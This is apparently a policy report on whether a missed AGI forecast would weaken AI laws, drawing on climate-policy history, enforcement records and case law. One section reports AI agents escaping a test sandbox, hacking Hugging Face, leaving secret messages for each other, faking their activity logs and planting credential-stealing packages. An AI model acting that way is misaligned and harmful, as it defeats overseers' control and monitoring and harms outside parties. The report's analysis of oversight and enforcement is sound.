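Ebell's own article, *Environmental apocalypse predictions have failed for half a century* (2019), says Al Gore predicted in 2009 that the North Pole would be completely free of ice in five years. Gore had cited a 75 percent chance that this would happen during some summer months within five to seven years. The ice remained in every one of those summers, so his forecast still looks bad, but omitting the hedges makes it look worse.

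Ebell used the list against the climate strike and the Green New Deal, Ocasio-Cortez's plan for huge public investment in clean energy and jobs. Congress never passed that plan, but it did pass the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, in 2022, three years after the list came out. Perhaps the ridicule made legislators more cautious about how they described the law, whose title doesn't mention climate.

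Britain offers a better test, because a prominent countdown there ran out while a major climate law was in force. In August 2008, Andrew Simms and the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, announced that the world had 100 months before it could reach a tipping point for runaway warming, and put a ticking clock online. That November, Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, which required Britain to cut its emissions by 80 percent by 2050.

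The clock stopped on December 1, 2016. Hulme (2016), in *Deadline-ism*, pointed out that the climate had not passed a tipping point that week and that campaigners already had new deadlines to choose from. The UK's Climate Change Act survived the missed deadline, and Parliament tightened the Act's target to net zero in June 2019, while campaigners were promoting a new 12-year deadline.

Perhaps few people outside the climate movement were following the deadline, so this was an easier test than a missed AGI date would be. But it shows that a movement can easily replace an expired deadline with a new one, at least while public concern is growing.

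### Australia's carbon price

Australia's Labor government began charging large polluters for their emissions in July 2012, at A$23 per metric ton of carbon dioxide. Tony Abbott, who led the conservative opposition, campaigned against what he called the carbon tax and won the September 2013 election. Parliament repealed the charge in July 2014.

Abbott (2013) told Parliament that the election had been a referendum on the carbon tax (*Introduction of Clean Energy Legislation (Carbon Tax Repeal) Bill 2013*). According to Climate Control News, he called repeal the first economic reform of the new Parliament. When he brought the bill back in June 2014, Abbott (2014) promised repeal would save the average family A$550 a year, remove a A$9 billion burden on the economy and help create jobs. His treasurer, Joe Hockey, said the tax increased "the cost of everything" (*Question Time*, an exchange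 published by the legislator Keith Pitt).

None of these reasons depends on a failed climate prediction. Abbott didn't argue in these speeches that Australia could stop cutting emissions. He proposed replacing the tax with a fund that would pay companies to use energy more efficiently, along with storing carbon in soil and planting 20 million trees. Albanese (2013), in *Clean Energy Legislation (Carbon Tax Repeal) Bill 2013, Second Reading*, defended the carbon price as risk management, an argument that doesn't depend on a predicted date either.

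The savings claimed for the repeal were disputed. A speaker in Canberra's local assembly, recorded in ACT Hansard (2014), put the saving for an average Canberra household at A$320 a year and noted that earlier tax cuts had already given people about A$300. By that count, the tax had cost them a net amount of about A$20 a year. The speaker also objected that Abbott's A$550 figure included costs businesses had never passed on, such as those for clothing and air travel.

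The most famous failed forecast in this debate was Abbott's 2011 prediction that the carbon tax would wipe Whyalla, a steel town in South Australia, off the map. Whyalla was still there two years after the tax began, but Parliament repealed the tax anyway.

### Britain's Climate Change Act

In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won the next election. She said that climate change was real, but that the Act had imposed costs and red tape on the country without reducing global emissions. The Conservatives wanted to replace it with a strategy for cheap and reliable energy. Theresa May, whose Conservative government had set the net zero target, called the promise a catastrophic mistake.

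Badenoch's complaint was about the legal target. Earlier in 2025 she had said that Britain couldn't reach net zero by 2050 without a serious fall in living standards or bankruptcy. That is a forecast about the cost of meeting the target, and its strength doesn't depend on whether predictions about the climate were correct. Expensive electricity and competition from Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives that opposes net zero, explain the timing much better than the clock that had stopped nearly nine years before.

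AI laws have no comparable target. SB 53 doesn't require California to reduce the risk of catastrophe by a set percentage by a set year, so opponents can't calculate the cost of meeting such a target or show that the state missed it.

### American reversals since 2025

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the US to withdraw from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, arguing that such agreements unfairly burdened the American economy and taxpayers. That July, Congress cut short many of the clean energy credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, and the savings helped pay for tax cuts. Republicans who supported ending the credits early also complained that wind and solar power were unreliable.

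In September 2025, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that climate change was a "con job" and that the organization's predictions had been wrong. According to Trump, a UN official had said in 1989 that global warming could wipe entire nations off the map within a decade. The official, Noel Brown, had said that rising seas could do so if governments failed to reverse the warming trend by 2000, so Trump had again treated a deadline for action as a forecast of when the disaster would happen.

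This speech came two months after Congress cut the credits, so it can't have caused the cuts. It may have helped to justify later steps, such as the administration's decision in February 2026 to revoke the finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. But Trump had been calling climate change a hoax long before he first became president, and a better record of predictions probably wouldn't have changed his mind.

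Nobody has measured exactly how much of the case for each reversal rested on failed predictions, but the main reasons are clear enough for a rough comparison:

| Law or policy | What happened | Main reasons given | Role of failed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's carbon price | Repealed in July 2014 | Household bills, jobs, the election result | Almost none |
| UK Climate Change Act | Conservatives pledged repeal in October 2025; still in force | Energy costs, red tape, little effect on global emissions | Almost none |
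| US clean energy credits | Cut short in July 2025 | Cost to the budget, reliability of wind and solar | Small |
| US climate policy under Trump more broadly | Withdrawal from Paris, repeal of federal rules | Energy prices, burden on the economy, climate change as a "con job" | Prominent in speeches, secondary in the main decisions |

Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) passes on a warning that climate skeptics will use 2030 to challenge the science if the world reaches that year more or less safely. They probably will, and opponents of AI laws will probably do the same in January 2028 if AGI has not arrived. But the politicians who set out to repeal climate laws in Australia and Britain relied on complaints about cost. Opponents of SB 53 would find it hard to copy Abbott's campaign, because the law does not noticeably raise a family's electricity bill.

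## Can an AI law stay on the books and go unenforced?

An AI law can easily go unenforced. New York City did little to enforce its law on hiring software, and President Trump suspended the law against TikTok for about a year after the Supreme Court had upheld it. The frontier AI laws have fared better so far. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, near the end of SB 53's first year in force, but it relied on older and broader laws. A missed AGI date could make it easier to neglect these laws, though a few years without incidents would probably have a larger effect.

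### How public attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs described the usual course of public concern in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about what he called the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

1. A problem is already serious and some experts are alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, and politicians promise to solve the problem.
3. People realize how much a solution would cost, and that some groups benefit from leaving things as they are.
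4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer issue takes over the news.
5. The issue gets only occasional bursts of attention, though the agencies and programs created in the second stage usually carry on.

Downs thought an issue was most likely to go through this cycle if it hurt only a minority, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful few, and if it was dull to watch. AI fits the first two conditions fairly well, because frontier models have directly harmed few people and many people like using them. But AI is rarely dull, and each new model or incident can bring back the public's attention.

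John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, applied a similar idea to finance in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). Banks usually get their way because they are few, rich and permanently organized, while investors are numerous and disorganized. A crash makes voters angry enough for politicians to pass strict rules over the banks' objections. Once markets recover, voters stop paying attention while the banks keep lobbying, and regulators gradually loosen the rules. Coffee called this rise and fall the regulatory sine curve.

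For example, after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress required outside auditors to check public companies' internal financial controls. Regulators kept postponing that duty for the smallest companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them in the Dodd-Frank Act, itself a response to a financial crisis. The pattern continued after Coffee wrote. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets had automatically faced the strictest supervision, but in 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, failed in March 2023.

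Some of Coffee's opponents wanted crisis laws to have sunset clauses because legislators write such laws in a hurry. Coffee thought this would let the industry win, since the laws would come up for renewal just when the public had lost interest. That is a good argument against adding a sunset clause to SB 53, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone's forecast was right.

### Why neglect is cheaper than repeal

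SB 53 would be easier to neglect than to repeal. Repeal would take a bill, majorities in both chambers and the governor's signature, and legislators would have to explain their recorded votes after the next disaster. An official can neglect the law just by leaving a post vacant. Enforcement needs money, staff and political support every year, so supporters have to defend it in every budget, and losing once may be enough to stop it.

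Neglect can also do nearly as much damage. A company deciding whether to obey a law will compare the cost of obeying with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a company thinks it has a 50 percent chance of paying SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, a violation costs it $500,000 on average. If the enforcement staff shrinks and the chance falls to 2 percent, the cost is $20,000, although the text of the law still says $1 million. (Bad publicity can cost a company more than either figure, but publicity also depends on somebody finding the violation.)

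Evidence on whether agencies outlast public interest is mixed. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that of 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923, 148 remained in 1973. David Lewis later found that 62 percent of agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997, often through reorganization. Downs expected new agencies to survive, and the Environmental Protection Agency, founded in 1970 at the height of the enthusiasm he was writing about, still exists.

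A law can stay on the books and go unenforced. In the early 1980s Anne Gorsuch, President Reagan's first head of the EPA, cut the agency's budget by about a fifth and brought fewer cases against polluters. She resigned in 1983 after a fight with Congress, and her successor rebuilt much of the agency's work. Officials can reverse this kind of neglect, but it helps if the agency is large and someone in Congress is watching it. California has no equivalent agency for AI. According to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*, SB 53 created no dedicated regulator and scattered the work among existing offices.

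### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest American precedent, because it also relies on companies to publish documents about their AI. Since July 2023, it has required employers who use software to screen applicants for jobs or promotions to have the software independently audited each year for race and sex bias, post a summary of the audit, and notify candidates. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

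For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit. The rest weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its software does. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, which is why the study is called *Null Compliance*.

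The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that the city's consumer protection department had done little to check whether companies were complying with the law. The department relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, operators sent 75 percent of them to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

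No forecast had failed here, and nobody had campaigned against the law by arguing that its premise was wrong. Job applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so a system that relies on complaints will receive very few. Frontier AI laws have the same weakness, since most of what could go wrong happens inside a company.

### The TikTok law

The TikTok case is different because the government openly chose not to enforce the law. In April 2024 Congress passed a law banning the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it by January 19, 2025. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. On January 20 President Trump took office and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, then extended the pause in four more orders. The law allowed a single extension of 90 days, and only if a sale was already under way.

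App stores faced a penalty of up to $5,000 per user, a theoretical maximum of $850 billion for about 170 million American users. Apple and Google removed the app at first, but they restored it in February after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be liable. In January 2026 ByteDance handed control of the American business to a group of mostly American investors, keeping a stake of just under 20 percent. The threat of a ban had probably helped to produce that deal, but for a year the law was not applied as Congress had written it.

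Large majorities of both parties had voted for the TikTok ban, and the fear that China could use the app to spy on or influence Americans was no less plausible in 2025 than in 2024. But the president's view of TikTok had changed, and he credited the app with helping him among young voters. A federal AI law would face the same risk of going unenforced, whether or not AGI arrived on time. State laws are less exposed to this risk because the president can't order a state attorney general to stop enforcing them, and California's voters elect their attorney general separately from the governor.

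### Missing authorities in Europe

The EU's AI Act gave member states until August 2, 2025 to name the national authorities that would enforce much of it, and many missed the date. In those countries, companies had duties under the law but no national AI regulator to check on them. The delays were mostly due to slow administration rather than governments changing their minds about the law. Even so, the European Commission later cited them when it proposed postponing other parts of the Act, which shows that delays in setting up enforcement can become a reason to weaken a law.

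The gap matters less for frontier models, since the Commission enforces those rules itself through its AI Office.

### California's first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks. The law requires OpenAI to follow its own safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking that framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The framework called for special safeguards to keep a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research if it posed a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category but, according to the Midas Project, had not applied the safeguards.

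OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive test for such independence. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

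This dispute shows that SB 53 may be hard to enforce, even for a willing official. The company writes the rule and can later say what the rule meant. Employers similarly judge whether Local Law 144 covers them. A court could reject a strained interpretation, but only if somebody brought a case.

The state did much more after July, when hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. Holtzclaw (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, reports that the state wants a court to impose civil penalties and make the company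 change its practices.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of stonewalling. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state as saying that OpenAI handed over material that included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI has said that it is tightening its test environments and monitoring.

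Some of this conduct sounds like what SB 53 forbids, since the law also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. Bonta's lawyers may have preferred laws that courts have interpreted for decades and that don't depend on how much computation went into a model. California could have brought its biggest AI case so far without SB 53.

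Other enforcers also turned to general laws. On August 4 a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about its failure to check that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* mentions consumer protection and data privacy laws that the company may have broken. The attorneys general of Iowa and Pennsylvania are both Republicans, so interest in enforcement isn't limited to the party that passed the frontier AI laws.

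In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). If courts let private groups bring such cases, enforcement could continue even if the attorney general lost interest in AI. By contrast, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53.

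### Did companies have to report the summer's incidents?

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

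Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked whether the attack met the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois share. Three of the definition's four categories require at least an injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

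- **Deception:** In July Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable, because it wasn't publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **The test:** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes the law to exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, since OpenAI was measuring hacking skill and had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company.
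- **Catastrophic risk:** They considered this the hardest condition to meet, because the attack caused little financial damage and was a long way from mass deaths.

The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The third condition could still have excluded the attack, but Cal OES would have had good reason to reconsider the question.

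Public data also doesn't confirm whether the internal model mainly responsible for the attack used more than 10^26 operations in training, according to the recommendations for California in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. If it used fewer, it wasn't a frontier model under SB 53. The paper comes from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where Arnold and Llerena also work.

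Cal OES applied the law as it understood it, and the law covered very little, so officials were not ignoring a duty to act. For the public, the result is similar to non-enforcement, because the state learned about the attack from OpenAI and Hugging Face rather than from a mandatory report. Cal OES also has few powers once a report arrives. LawAI says that a developer need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description, and that SB 53 doesn't let the office demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

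Europe has a regulator and did slightly better, but OpenAI still largely decided what to report to it. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, although the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably covers only physical damage to property. The Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials.

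California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident. But Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide how hard to push for the new definition.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, presents the law as a way to collect evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks them. The report says California must strengthen the outside organizations that evaluate models and make sure the state gets enough information about serious incidents. By that standard, companies' disclosures were mostly taken on trust in the first year, with little verification. Michael Chen, a member of the report's writing group, now works at Cal OES, which is a small sign of progress.

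### New York and Illinois

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so its new AI office has no enforcement record yet. The office has an advantage over California's arrangement because it belongs to the Department of Financial Services, an experienced regulator of banks and insurers. The department covers most of its costs by charging the companies it supervises. If it funds the AI office the same way, the office will depend less on annual budget negotiations. But bank examiners aren't AI experts, and the office will start with the same narrow definition of reportable incidents that left Cal OES with so little to do.

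Illinois has set itself a harder task by requiring large developers to have independent auditors from January 2028. Those auditors will need to be competent and have enough access to do the work. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access voluntarily when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Mission Local, it limited them to an 18-day period, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An Illinois auditor who accepted similar limits could produce a report that formally satisfied the law but gave the state little information.

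If AGI has just missed its predicted date when the first audits are due, developers could ask for a year's delay on the ground that the technology is less urgent than people thought. This would be a much smaller request than repeal, and legislators who had voted for the law could agree to it without admitting a mistake. But the delay could become permanent. Regulators kept postponing the audit rule for small public companies until Congress dropped it.

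### Would a missed date speed up neglect?

A missed AGI date would weaken political support for enforcement before it affected the other things enforcement needs. An official who wanted to move two investigators from AI to wildfire fraud would find it easier in a year when newspapers were mocking AGI forecasts. The timing of state budgets would also help, because California's governor must propose a budget by January 10 and New York's usually does so that month too. If 2027 ended without AGI, the first spending plans would follow within weeks.

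Even so, a missed date would probably have only a modest effect. The neglect in New York City, Washington and Europe was not caused by a failed forecast, which suggests that AI laws already face a serious risk of neglect and that a missed date would add only slightly to it. So far, the frontier AI laws have also not gone through Downs's fourth stage, in which public interest declines. Instead, incidents in 2026 increased public attention, and California's enforcement became more aggressive as the year went on.

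The greater danger is a long stall in AI progress combined with few incidents. Even if nobody decided that the forecasts had been wrong, attorneys general would have less reason to assign scarce lawyers to AI, and legislators would stop holding hearings about it. But if incidents continued through 2028, an attorney general who ignored them because AGI hadn't arrived would be taking an obvious political risk.

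### What to watch

Outsiders can't easily tell when a law is being neglected. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain SB 53's incident reports through records requests, and that even legislators' copies may have trade secrets removed. But the state must publish some information. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* lists the duties that begin by January 1, 2027, and the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* is a public tracker with a space for the date the office files each yearly report.

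| What to check | When | Possible sign of neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES's report on safety incidents | January 1, 2027, then yearly | The filing date stays blank |
| California attorney general's summary of whistleblower reports | By January 1, 2027, then yearly | No summary, or one without useful detail |
| State budgets | Early each year | No money or posts for AI enforcement |
| Staff at Cal OES and New York's AI office | From January 2027 | Long vacancies, no technical experts |
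| New York's first yearly report | January 2028 | It comes late or recommends nothing after a year of incidents |
| Illinois's audits | From January 2028 | Postponement, or auditors without access to internal models |
| Investigations and penalties | Any time | Detailed complaints that get no public answer |

A late report from Cal OES is easier to interpret than an empty one, because the reporting threshold is so high that the office could do its job perfectly and still have no incidents to describe. A lack of penalties could likewise mean that companies are obeying the law or that nobody is checking. New York's Comptroller settled that question for Local Law 144 by examining the same 32 companies as the city and comparing the results. California's legislature could ask the State Auditor to do something similar with SB 53, starting with whether the developers followed their own published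 frameworks.

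## Can a court strike down a law because its forecast failed?

An American court can strike down a law because the facts behind it have changed, but a wrong forecast is very unlikely to be enough on its own. When legislatures regulate ordinary business, courts let them guess about the future. Courts ask for more evidence when a law makes companies publish information, as all three state frontier AI laws do. SB 53's greatest legal risk is therefore probably a First Amendment (free speech) challenge, a risk it would face even if AGI arrived in 2027.

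### What findings do in court

A legislative finding creates no duties, so nobody can violate it. Judges use findings to help work out what the legislature meant when an operative provision is unclear. If someone challenges the law, the findings can also help the state defend it by showing what problem the legislature thought it was solving.

A law can survive even if its findings are false. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on one method of abortion. Congress had found that no medical school taught the method and that doctors agreed it was never medically necessary. The Court said the evidence contradicted both findings.

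A law can also survive without findings. Illinois included none in SB 315, so the state's lawyers would have to explain its purpose themselves.

### How closely courts look

The effect of a failed forecast depends on which test the court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the three tests that courts use for laws compelling speech. A fourth test, rational-basis review, covers most other business regulation.

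| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show | Effect of a failed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Ordinary business regulation | Any plausible reason | Almost none |
| *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product or service | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without undue burden | Small, unless the forecast was the only reason |
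| Intermediate scrutiny | Other rules about commercial speech | A substantial interest, and a law that directly advances it without going further than necessary | Could be serious |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other laws that dictate what someone must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | Could be fatal, but few laws pass this test anyway |

Under rational-basis review, the state needs almost no evidence to defend a law. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), satellite television operators challenged a federal law that required some of them, but not others, to get a local franchise. The Supreme Court upheld the law, holding that a legislature may act on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence". To win, a challenger has to rule out every reason that could support the law, including reasons the legislature never considered.

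A challenger may lose even after proving that a prediction was wrong. Minnesota banned plastic milk containers to reduce waste and save energy, and the state's courts concluded from the evidence that the ban would not work. In *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the ban because legislators could reasonably have believed that it would work.

The findings in Sanders's moratorium on data centers contain more dated predictions than any other AI bill's, but the moratorium would restrict construction rather than speech, so a court would probably apply the test that is easiest for a law to pass. Builders would therefore be unlikely to overturn it by showing that office workers still had jobs, though they might have other claims, such as a demand for compensation.

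Predictions need more support under the stricter tests. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, cable companies challenged a 1992 law that made them carry local broadcast channels. Congress had predicted that many local stations would decline or close without the law. In 1994 the Supreme Court said it owed such predictions substantial deference but sent the case back for more evidence. In 1997 it upheld the law five to four. The majority asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not whether the forecast was correct.

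California later cited *Turner* to defend its ban on selling violent video games to children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court applied strict scrutiny instead and refused to give the state the same deference. California lost because the evidence of harm was uncertain.

### When changed facts have mattered

Congress imposed rent control in Washington, D.C., in 1919 because of a housing emergency after the First World War. It extended the law and declared in 1922 that the emergency still existed. The owners of the Chastleton apartment building then challenged an order that reduced their rents. In *Chastleton v. Sinclair* (1924), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a law that depends on an emergency may cease to operate when the emergency ends. He added that a court can't "shut its eyes to an obvious mistake" in what a legislature declares. Holmes thought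 the emergency was over by 1924, but the disputed rents dated from 1922, so the Court sent the case back for evidence about that year.

The Supreme Court repeated the principle in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), which upheld a federal ban on shipping "filled milk" (skimmed milk with added vegetable fat) between states. The Court said a challenger could attack a law that depended on particular facts by showing that those facts no longer existed. In 1972 the same company, renamed Milnot, persuaded a federal judge in Illinois that the ban had become irrational because very similar products were sold legally. So a challenge based on changed facts can succeed even under the test that is easiest for a law to pass, but this one came 49 years after the law passed.

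The best-known modern case is *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013). The Voting Rights Act made certain states and counties get federal approval before changing their election rules. Congress chose these places with a formula based on voting data from 1964, 1968 and 1972, and renewed the formula in 2006 without updating it. The Supreme Court struck down the formula by five votes to four, saying it had "no logical relation to the present day". The duty to get approval stayed in the statute, but without a formula it applied to hardly anyone.

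In *Do Laws Have a Constitutional Shelf Life?*, Larsen (2015) calls this reason for striking down a law puzzling, because the case did not depend on whether Congress originally had the power to pass the Voting Rights Act. The formula was constitutional when Congress wrote it and became unconstitutional as the country changed.

A good argument for letting courts strike down such laws is that legislatures rarely revisit old ones, so people can carry a burden for decades after the reason for it has gone. But legislators can hold hearings and commission studies, while judges mostly see the evidence the two sides bring them. The facts may also have changed because the law is working. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg made this point in her dissent in *Shelby County*, comparing the decision to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you aren't getting wet. Supporters of SB 53 could use the same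 argument.

*Changed Circumstances and Judicial Review*, a note in the New York University Law Review, argues that whether a court should consider new facts depends on the constitutional test it is applying. When the test concerns the legislature's motive, the court should generally use the facts as they were when the law passed. When the test concerns how well the law fits its purpose, the court must at least consider what has changed. The tests for compelled speech are mostly about fit, so by this reasoning a judge in 2029 would have to consider how AI had developed since 2025.

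A few writers would go much further. In *Mr. Justice Nemo's Social Statics*, Sidak considers what would happen if courts struck down every law with a demonstrably false premise, and complains that judges now rely on theories nobody could disprove. American courts have not adopted this idea, and *Clover Leaf Creamery* would have been decided the other way if they had.

These precedents don't quite fit a missed AGI date. In each, the challenger pointed to a condition that had existed and then ended or changed, such as the housing shortage. But if 2027 passes without AGI, the event that legislators feared will not have happened yet, and forecasters will probably still expect it.

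SB 53's computing threshold is the part of the law most exposed to an argument like *Shelby County*'s. According to LawAI, more efficient algorithms will probably soon produce models that outperform today's frontier models despite being trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. By 2029 the threshold might miss some of the most dangerous models while covering harmless ones. The yearly review of definitions gives legislators a chance to fix this, but if they ignored its recommendations for several years, a challenger could cite those recommendations as evidence.

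Courts may also struggle to keep up with the facts. *Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Benjamin, 1999) examines technology cases in which the facts changed between the trial and the appeal, including a 1997 Supreme Court decision about indecency on the internet. AI changes even faster. California's main AI disclosure case has already gone 11 months without a decision from the appeals court. At the rate METR reported in November, time horizons would grow about eightfold in that time.

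### Can a state make AI companies publish reports?

No developer appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois SB 315 yet. The case to watch concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries instead of suing, according to Sokhansanj.

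In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end.

One of Bernal's reasons is useful to defenders of AI safety laws. xAI had cited a legislative analysis of the bill to argue that California's real aim was to remove bias from training data. Bernal replied that the passage xAI cited came from a supporter's testimony, not from a legislator or the statute. By that reasoning, a campaigner's warning about AGI in 2027 shouldn't count against a law that never mentions AGI. The same warning would be harder to dismiss if the legislature had put it in the law's findings.

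On November 18 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, to reverse Bernal's decision. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had published no ruling by November 28. Transformer reports that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten the frontier AI laws in all three states. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose group filed a brief on California's side, thinks the state will probably win. A broad ruling against California would not bind courts in New York or Illinois, although judges there might find it persuasive.

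The Ninth Circuit had ruled on a similar question only nine days before xAI's appearance. Business groups including the US Chamber of Commerce had challenged two California laws that make large companies report on climate change, as Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, describes. The court treated different kinds of report very differently:

- **A company's own emissions, and those from the energy it buys:** The court let this requirement stand under intermediate scrutiny. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the judges credited studies in which mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.
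- **Emissions by suppliers, customers and others:** The court found this requirement probably unconstitutional under strict scrutiny. Companies would often have to rely on estimates about other people's conduct, and the information had too weak a link to investors' decisions.
- **Financial risks from climate change:** This requirement also failed strict scrutiny. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges objected to making companies predict uncertain matters such as future legislation and lawsuits, and give opinions on a politically contested subject.

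The ruling was preliminary, so the parties can still argue the full case. But the distinction between past facts and predictions matters for SB 53, which requires developers to disclose both. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts when it releases a model, and large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The Ninth Circuit has also ruled on two other California disclosure laws that Sokhansanj and Arnold discuss, one about social media companies' content policies and one about online risks to children.

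| What SB 53 makes companies publish | Closest Ninth Circuit ruling | Likely prospects |
|---|---|---|
| A model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | A company's own emissions: allowed for now | Good |
| The company's safety framework | Social media policies: the court blocked the law but suggested a state could require companies to disclose existing policies | Fairly good |
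| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Climate-risk reports and reports on online risks to children: both blocked | Uncertain |

The risk summaries are easier to defend than the climate-risk reports in one way, because a developer describes tests of its own model under its own framework, and many of the results are facts, such as whether the model could break into a test network. But the conclusion that a model does or doesn't pose a catastrophic risk is closer to a prediction. Incident reports under SB 53 should be even easier to defend, since they describe past events.

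A missed AGI date could indirectly make these cases harder for the state. The lenient *Zauderer* test applies only to uncontroversial disclosures, a requirement courts have taken more seriously since a 2018 Supreme Court decision about pregnancy centers. Judges have refused to apply the test to cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Catastrophic AI risk is already disputed, and President Trump has called it a hoax. If the missed date made AI risk a subject of partisan ridicule, a company could argue more convincingly that the state was forcing it to take sides.

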